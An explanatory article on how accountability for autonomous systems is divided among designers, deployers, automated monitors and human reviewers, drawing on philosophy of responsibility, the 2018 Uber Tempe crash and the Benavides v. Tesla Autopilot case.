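# Who answers for an autonomous system: dividing accountability among designers, automated monitors and human reviewers

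## The designer, the monitor and the reviewer

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, programs that read X-ray images, and AI agents that write and run software. Because such systems make mistakes, people rarely run them without safeguards. The company that builds one limits what it can do, other software monitors it while it runs, and a person checks its work or stands ready to stop it. When somebody is still harmed, each of the people involved can blame the others. Engineers, courts, legislators and philosophers have tried to work out how to divide the responsibility.

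An office assistant shows who the parties are. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a "secretary agent", an AI program that handles a research group leader's mail. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, arranging and declining meetings, and passing on whatever needs her attention. One day it forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person.

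Suppose a software company built the agent and the researcher's university bought it for its staff. The software company is the designer, which is usually called the "developer" in writing on AI, the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act, and the "manufacturer" in product liability law. The university has switched on an automated monitor, a filter that scans outgoing mail and holds back anything that looks confidential. The researcher, who is supposed to look over the agent's work, is the human reviewer.

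The university is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and decides which mailboxes it may open. A deployer often employs the reviewer and configures the monitor, so it controls how much time the reviewer has and how often the monitor interrupts her. Its role is easy to overlook because it neither wrote the software nor approved the message. According to Baum and colleagues, the provider must give its customers a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must appoint somebody competent to oversee it.

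### Where the human stands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people watch a system and intervene when they see a risk. Oversight can take place at different points in the work, and the time it takes varies greatly between them.

The researcher could approve every action before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human "in the loop". If the agent handles forty messages an hour and she spends a minute on each, checking takes forty minutes. As Baum and colleagues point out, this turns delegation back into a series of individual decisions and uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. People who have to approve too many requests also tend to start approving them out of habit, which is called approval fatigue.

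She could instead let the agent act and keep the power to stop it, as a human "on the loop". She would not need to spend a fixed number of minutes on each message, but she would have to watch the agent for as long as it runs, and attention drifts when a system seldom fails. When something goes wrong, she may have only seconds to stop it.

Or she could read the log on Friday afternoon. Half an hour a week might be enough, but the manuscript will already have gone by then. Later review can, however, reveal some harms that only show up across many decisions. In one version of the example, each decision to decline a meeting is reasonable on its own, but over a week the agent mostly turns down students asking for supervision.

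Baum and colleagues want to do part of the work before the agent starts. The researcher would write down the agent's purposes, its limits, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask, then revise the document after inspecting what happened. They offer this as a complement to watching the agent and stopping it. How well it works depends on how well the researcher can put into words what matters to her.

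Large organisations usually combine several kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three. One is real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report. Another is the slower work of developers, who review performance over many cases and retrain the system. The third is the work of compliance officers, who enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues treat warning software as support for the people doing this work.

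### What the monitor misses

If a monitor holds back only suspicious messages, the researcher might read five an hour instead of forty. Her protection then depends on what the monitor lets through.

Many monitors score each action and block any that scores above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 messages leave the university each day and ten of them are dangerous. At a strict setting, the filter stops nine of the dangerous messages and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. At a looser setting, it stops six dangerous messages and only ten harmless ones. The false negative rate, the share of dangerous messages that get through, rises from 10% to 40%, while the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages blocked, falls from 10% to about 1%. Whoever chooses the looser setting accepts three more leaks a day in exchange for 89 fewer needless interruptions for staff.

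Nobody can sue the filter over those leaks. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an AI system cannot answer in law for its own acts because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue that current machines cannot be morally responsible either, because blame and punishment make sense only for someone whom they can affect. They leave open whether future machines might qualify. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) concludes that a component unable to bear responsibility cannot take a share of it, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. Responsibility for a miss by the filter therefore lies with the engineers who built the detector, the university that set the threshold, or the researcher who relied on it.

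### Four meanings of "responsible"

Whether the designer, the monitor or the reviewer is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means. It can mean only that someone or something caused an outcome. In an example from Lauwaert and Oimann, a laboratory scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, which kills colleagues. She is responsible for the deaths in this sense, but hardly anyone would condemn her.

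If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be responsible in the sense of deserving blame. The two philosophers hold that this kind of responsibility requires a causal link, the capacity to weigh options and decide, and knowledge of what might follow. Ignorance does not excuse a person who had a duty to know. For example, a driver who runs a red light cannot excuse herself by saying she had never heard of the rule.

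Responsibility can also mean having to explain what one did. Baum and colleagues argue that the researcher must answer for the manuscript whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She must explain what she told the agent to protect and how often she checked.

Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Someone can be liable without being to blame at all. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, and an insurer may pay for both. A criminal conviction, however, cannot be transferred to someone else.

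The two main legal grounds for compensation are negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, the injured party has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person or company would have, and so caused the harm. If the manuscript contained a partner firm's trade secret, the firm might argue that no reasonable university would let an AI agent send attachments to outsiders unchecked. Strict liability does not require carelessness. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone commonly has to compensate them however careful it was, although the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Product liability mostly covers bodily injury and damaged property, so it would probably not help the partner firm much.

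When several parties contributed to a loss, a court or jury may divide the fault in percentages, which is called apportionment. If the firm lost $100,000 and a jury put 50% of the fault on the software company, 40% on the university and 10% on the researcher, their shares would be $50,000, $40,000 and $10,000. In some legal systems each party owes only its own share. In others the firm can collect the whole sum from whichever party has money, and that party must then try to recover the other parties' shares from them. An injured person who was also careless usually receives less.

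### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that somebody can fairly take a share. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines nobody can.

His argument starts from ordinary objects. If a candle burns the house down during normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, which for a candle is common knowledge, separates the two cases. An owner who knows how the object will behave takes over control of it, and therefore responsibility for it. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives based on them.

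A machine that learns while in use disrupts this handover. Matthias imagines an office tower's lift system that adapts to traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. No operator gave a wrong command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system improves on average, but it could not have predicted this particular wait, because the program's parameters changed after installation and learning by trial and error inevitably produces errors. Adding a human supervisor does not help where the machine has better information than the person or runs too fast to follow, or where no expert is available, which may be the reason for using the machine. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines. The result is a responsibility gap, a class of harms for which it would be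 unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Another of Matthias's examples supports the opposite conclusion. The makers of a program for diagnosing lung cancer tuned it to avoid missing cancers, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks this helps to excuse the programmer, who he says did the best anyone could. He may be right, but somebody still chose which kind of error patients would suffer, just as somebody chooses the threshold of a mail filter. A person who makes such a choice can at least explain it.

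Most critics look for responsibility earlier in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin with a drunk driver who cannot control the car when it crashes but chose to drink knowing that he would drive. They extend this "tracing" to several people. A pilot ought to check the aircraft's systems before relying on them, but has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may pass to whoever did that work badly. Lauwaert and Oimann use a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control then, but knew of the risk and took it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports the philosopher Deborah Johnson's view that responsibility gaps arise only from deliberate human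 decisions about how to build and deploy these systems.

Tracing shows that losing control in the moment doesn't excuse everybody, but it helps much less in deciding whom to hold responsible. The driver with epilepsy knows about the illness. Someone riding in a self-driving car knows that cars hit cyclists, but may have only the manufacturer's claims about how often this one will do so, and in what conditions. Lauwaert and Oimann still call the user "the most obvious culprit", though they concede that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could or should have foreseen the harm.

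Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a less obvious way for a responsibility gap to open. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that military commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, the two groups have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no single person has both. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), no proposed solution has won a consensus, and solutions that keep humans in control risk losing the benefits of automation.

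### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually find someone to blame after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, and the technology appears sound. One of Elish's examples is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

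Rules written long before an accident can produce this result. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and they did not change as software took over most of the flying. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has by definition not malfunctioned, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that could have failed. Elish credits automation with making air travel much safer, and she thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot be. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that much technical work on AI safety similarly shifts responsibility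 onto front-line developers and end users.

Elish says that some automated systems have no moral crumple zone, and she expects one mainly in the first days after a widely reported accident, when journalists and officials are looking for a cause. Her subject is how the public, chiefly in America, perceives blame. She leaves legal liability aside, though she suspects that these perceptions also appear in official reports. To identify a crumple zone, one has to show both that the operator was blamed and that the operator had little control, because a person who saw the danger, had time to act and did nothing is at fault.

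### When a reviewer deserves blame

Four requirements for a reviewer recur in this literature: knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. The reviewer must know what the system can do in general and what it is doing now. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) lists common problems for people placed "in the loop", who may see only part of the situation, have little time to decide, and receive information in a form that biases them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that a person's presence guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The reviewer must also be allowed to say no and have a control that works. Gaube and colleagues warn that where these conditions are missing, oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for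 preventing harm but lack the means.

The researcher deserves blame if she saw a preview with the manuscript and the recipient's name on it, had ten minutes and a cancel button, and clicked "approve" without reading. But if she was getting forty previews an hour and none of them showed attachments, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

Tracing applies to reviewers too. Somebody who skips the training, or takes on a reviewing job knowing that nobody could do it properly, made a choice earlier on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users should check whether a system will let them do their duty before they rely on it, and that designers must make such a check practicable. But most of the four conditions are out of the reviewer's hands. The software company designed the preview. The university fixed her workload and decided whether she may switch the agent off, and the filter's threshold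 determines which messages reach her at all. Her conduct alone will not settle how much blame is hers, so each case calls for four questions:

1. What did the designer decide, and what did the deployer change or add?
2. What did the monitor watch, and what did it do when the danger appeared?
3. What did the human know, and how long did they have to act?
4. Who bore the blame, and who bore the cost?

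## Uber's test car in Tempe: the safety driver is prosecuted

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV to which the ride-hailing company Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Uber also chose the routes and employed the staff, so it was both designer and deployer. The human reviewer was Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old "vehicle operator" whose job was to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later charged her but not the company.

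### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. Travelling at about 45 mph and slowing a little for a planned right turn, it covered roughly 350 feet in that time.

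| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software registered and did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, standing still | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | Looked down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looked down |
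| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | Looked down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around; began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |
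| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Braked |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its category and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the category changed. Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but after each change the software had no record of her movement. It treated vehicles and bicycles as staying in their lane and unknown objects as stationary, so until the last second and a half it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

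Its designers had also made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They almost certainly knew that people did this, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its training course taught operators to look out for jaywalkers. Uber had foreseen the danger and relied on the operator to deal with it.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. The NTSB calls this delay "action suppression".

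Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. Unfinished software sometimes detects obstacles that aren't there, and a car that stops suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. The engineers accepted a higher risk of missing a real emergency in exchange for fewer needless stops, and they relied on the operator to handle what the software missed.

If the danger was still there after a second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits would prevent the collision. If it would, the car braked. If not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, rather than braking as hard as the limits allowed to make the impact less severe.

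Removing the one-second delay, which people often single out as the fatal flaw, would probably not have prevented this collision. Uber limited how abruptly the car could brake, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, but the software registered a collision course only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid the collision, the car would have had to brake more sharply than Uber allowed or recognise the danger sooner. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in experimental software, but objected to combining it with a rule against braking when it could only make a crash less severe.

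No alarm alerted Vasquez when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, too late for anyone to react usefully. Yet the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber relied on her to notice the danger without help from the software.

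The Volvo came from the factory with its own automated monitor, which warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The companies explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found on a closed track that the standard car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

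The technical conflict was also solvable. By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system took priority. They had also removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing on a one-mile loop at 25 mph or less, a much easier setting than Tempe.

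### One operator and a familiar route

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. The person in the driver's seat watched the road while a colleague used a laptop to record anything the software got wrong. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this let it put more cars on the road. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), which draws on interviews with former employees, reports that some of them heard the reason was to spread labour costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost was a factor. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

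Vasquez first trained as the person with the laptop. In October 2017 she began training to work alone, and by the night of the crash she had been round the loop 73 times with the software driving.

A camera filmed Vasquez on every trip. Uber banned phones at the wheel, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a colleague. They still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and she received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. A supervisor told Wired that the company did not monitor operators live because it did not want them to feel spied on.

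Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers about the car programme. According to Wired, he warned that some operators appeared to lack training and that they had damaged a car almost every other day in February. He wanted Uber to return to two people per car and to run far fewer cars. The car programme had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager and, according to the NTSB, had no experience of safety management.

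### Automation complacency

People who watch a machine that seldom fails gradually stop watching it closely. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. It gets worse as the machine gets more reliable, because the operator of a car that rarely needs correcting has less reason to keep looking at the road and, after dozens of uneventful laps, has learned that looking away usually does no harm.

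On her first lap on the night of the crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car would later hit Herzberg, and nothing happened. At 45 mph, the car would have covered a third of a mile in that time. When she came round again about 23 minutes later, she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Over the whole trip, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving.

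About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control within three seconds. She could respond to an alarm, but her job also required her to spot dangers for which no alarm sounded, and complacency impairs that kind of monitoring.

Uber could have learned from Google, which in 2013 let employees test its self-driving cars on their way to work and told them to watch the road. They instead typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep, and Wired reports that Google ended the experiment within weeks. Uber's own operators said it had been easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars often made mistakes.

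Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had become complacent too. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, he argued that they had dropped the second person because the tests were going so well. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

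### Probable cause and contributing causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement, and weak oversight by Arizona's Department of Transportation.

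Arizona did not require Uber, or any other company that kept a person in its test cars, to apply for permission to test or explain how it would keep that person attentive. The state set up an oversight committee in 2015, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it met only twice, and officials collected no safety information from the companies.

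In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. If people cannot stay vigilant in such a job, he asks, why is the operator the cause and the company that designed the job only a contributor? He says safety agencies tend to label the last event before an accident the "probable cause", and that event is nearly always something a driver or pilot did. He would rather ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the accident. That test points to Uber, which had months to act, rather than Vasquez, who had seconds.

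Green infers this meaning from the tradition of accident investigation, because the NTSB's report does not formally define "probable cause". The agency also states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars using its reports in civil suits for damages. Most readers will still take the term to mean the main culprit. Newsday (2023), for example, reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez's failure to be "the main cause of the crash".

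The wording also fits badly with how the system worked. Kroll and colleagues note that accidents can happen even when every component does what its specification requires. The car's software reported no faults on the night of the crash, and its delay and gentle slowing were both part of the design. An investigator who looks only for a part that failed to do its job will identify Vasquez but overlook the decisions that made so much depend on her.

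### The prosecution and the settlement

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), avoiding a civil trial in which a jury might have had to divide the fault.

The criminal case took more than five years. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) reports that they had worked together on a public safety campaign. The office handed the decision on charges to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County. Polk (2019) announced in a one-page letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but she did not explain why. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report on Uber's safety culture.

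Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County so that it could consider charges against Vasquez. Polk advised the police to have an expert determine what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, because the video of the collision probably gave a false impression. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020).

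On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, an "undesignated" felony that a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision. He told the judge that putting her in the car without a second employee had made a crash a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

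### How much of the blame was hers

The prosecutor had a strong case. Uber paid its operators about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, and their main task was to watch the road. Vasquez knew that phones were banned. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme from 9:16 pm, before the car reached the public road, until a minute after the crash. Starting a programme is a deliberate act, unlike a lapse of attention that a person doesn't notice.

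She also had the means to prevent the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. Herzberg appears on the video only about two seconds before impact, but human eyes see better at night than that camera did. When police repeated the scene four days later, an officer in the driver's seat could make out a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and looking for the colleague, so the test probably overstates how far away an ordinary driver could have seen Herzberg. Green thinks that some normal drivers would have hit her too. Even so, a driver who was looking ahead would have had a much better chance of stopping or slowing down.

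What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log shows she was not using it. Her lawyers later said she had been reading Uber staff messages on a work phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested that account. Even if it is true, she was looking away from the road, though perhaps for work.

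The best argument in her defense is that the job required more attention than anyone could sustain, and that Uber left her without adequate safeguards. Green calls the idea that anyone could watch the same monotonous road with full attention for 73 laps nonsense. Uber had removed the second operator, who might have kept her alert or told her to put her phone down. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking and had not equipped its own software to warn her in time. Uber knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in less than a year despite rarely checking. One of those it dismissed, Flavio Beltran, had designed the office poster against phone use. He and another dismissed operator told Wired that they would not have taken out their phones if a second person had still been in the car.

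These arguments are compatible because one concerns Vasquez's fault and the other concerns how to prevent such crashes. Vasquez could have left the phone in her bag, and complacency does not excuse a choice she made before the car reached the road. But replacing her with a more conscientious operator would have made only one car safer that night. Uber ran 40 cars in Tempe with 254 operators, and sooner or later one of them would have looked away at the wrong moment. Only Uber could change that, and it did so within nine months of the crash.

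Vasquez's case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because she had a working brake pedal and would have had time to use it if she had been watching. Even so, the penalties were lopsided. Uber paid a settlement, stopped testing in Arizona and rebuilt its safety organisation, but faced no criminal charge. Vasquez lost her job when Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, spent almost three years under a homicide charge and ended up with a conviction.

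## Tesla Autopilot: a jury divides the fault

Uber settled, so no jury had to divide the fault for the Tempe crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

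Tesla was the designer. McGee owned the car and chose where to use Autopilot, so he was both the deployer and the human reviewer. Most of the facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In it, she set out what the two sides agreed on and decided which claims and experts the jury would hear.

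### What Autopilot did on Card Sound Road

Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. This is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of automation, meaning the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. McGee knew that Autopilot did not stop at stop signs. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both work at up to 90 mph.

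On this kind of road, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, while the car continued to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the emergency braking.

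McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. At 62 mph, that would have given him about 11 seconds. The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 150 feet from the Tahoe, and the only notice was on the screen.

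Tesla said the detections came from a "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to collect data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. The emergency braking system, which was connected to the brakes, reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but the Tahoe was off the road and side-on.

### How the car checked on its driver

Autopilot's monitor measured the turning force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel to check whether he was paying attention. If it detected none, the car showed a message and then sounded increasingly insistent chimes. After three warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The driver could get round this by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive, which counted as starting a new drive.

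In the three months McGee owned the car, he struck out 23 times, roughly once on every 100-mile commute. On average, he restarted Autopilot two and a half minutes later. On the day of the crash, he had already struck out once and was one chime away from doing so again. Tesla recorded all of this but did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

For the last 20 seconds before impact, the monitor detected McGee's hands on the wheel, which Tesla cited as proof that he was in control of the car. But he was holding the wheel with one hand and feeling around for his phone with the other, and he could not see the road. Adjusting the monitor's sensitivity would not have fixed this false negative, because it measured his grip, not where he was looking. A camera pointed at his face could have detected that he wasn't watching the road.

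### The case against Tesla

Florida law has two tests for judging a product's design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Bloom held that the plaintiffs needed to satisfy only the consumer test. Under either test, a jury has to consider what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product, so it does not judge a 2019 car by the standards of 2025.

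The plaintiffs' first complaint was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road at all. Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, where there is no cross traffic. Card Sound Road has two undivided lanes, junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said Tesla could have used this information to make Autosteer unavailable there, a restriction engineers call geofencing.

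Tesla replied that in a Level 2 car the driver decides when to use the system. Bloom pointed out that Tesla did not leave that decision entirely to the driver. Autopilot would not work if the seat belt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off.

After investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. It sent the recommendations to six companies before 2019, and Tesla did not respond. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and Tesla said that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later rejected these.

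Moore proposed that Tesla should have suspended McGee's Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. On Moore's account, McGee would then either have been driving the car himself on 25 April or have been more careful, because he risked losing a feature he used for more than 84% of his driving time. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could say whether he would have been suspended that day. Bloom found this objection persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced a one-week suspension.

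This was probably the plaintiffs' strongest argument about the design. Tesla could have imposed a longer suspension without inventing anything or adding a sensor, by responding more strictly to warnings it was already recording. It is harder to show that this would have saved Benavides Leon. Drivers in ordinary cars also run that stop sign. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, thought that McGee had come to rely on the car to cover for him, but she conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot too.

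### What buyers had heard

McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, but also that he thought the car would brake for a parked vehicle. A driver can accept that he is responsible and still expect the car to prevent a crash if he makes a mistake. McGee had an obvious reason to emphasise that expectation after the crash, but Tesla's publicity made it plausible.

A Tesla commercial had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that the car's radar would detect any dense object ahead, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car would most likely brake to a complete stop if Autosteer was on. Two days before the crash, he predicted that within about a year, human intervention would make driving less safe.

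There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, and he denied that Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos online, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. If the plaintiffs had needed to prove that Tesla deceived McGee personally, the advertising might not have helped them much. Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation before the trial, according to the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, which takes the defence side.

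Bloom instead admitted Musk's general statements about Autopilot under the consumer test, because an ordinary buyer's expectations depend partly on what the company has told the public. She excluded predictions about fully self-driving cars, although Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers used them anyway. A company's marketing can therefore make the company liable for a crash even if the driver never saw the marketing, because it raises the standard that the product has to meet.

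The evidence of what buyers believed was mixed. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. But the crash depended on a more modest belief, that the car would brake for an obstacle. Years later NHTSA concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

### Tesla's defence

After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. It argued mainly that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark on a road he knew well, with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. Moore himself had agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision.

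Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have done better, reporting that none of the top-rated models it tested from that year could have avoided a crash in these circumstances. Carmakers limited emergency braking to vehicles in the same lane to avoid false alarms, the same concern that led Uber's engineers to delay braking in Tempe. Tesla had a much stronger argument on braking. It had an interest in its own test results, but Moore never firmly claimed that the emergency brakes should have worked here.

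Tesla's comparison with other carmakers is less decisive on the other two complaints. More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and Tesla says that only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to certain roads. That car let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which arguably called for stricter limits. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. These figures show that Tesla followed common practice, but Tesla also knew that at least one of its customers was striking out on every commute, which was not necessarily true of an ordinary competitor's customers.

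McGee's failure to read the manual also helped Tesla. In Florida, a missing or inadequate warning generally cannot be the legal cause of an injury if the person never read the warnings provided. Tesla added that the car had given him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The pre-trial record lists no alert between the message about the brakes and the one that appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, so most of those warnings must have come early or had little effect by the time he reached for the phone.

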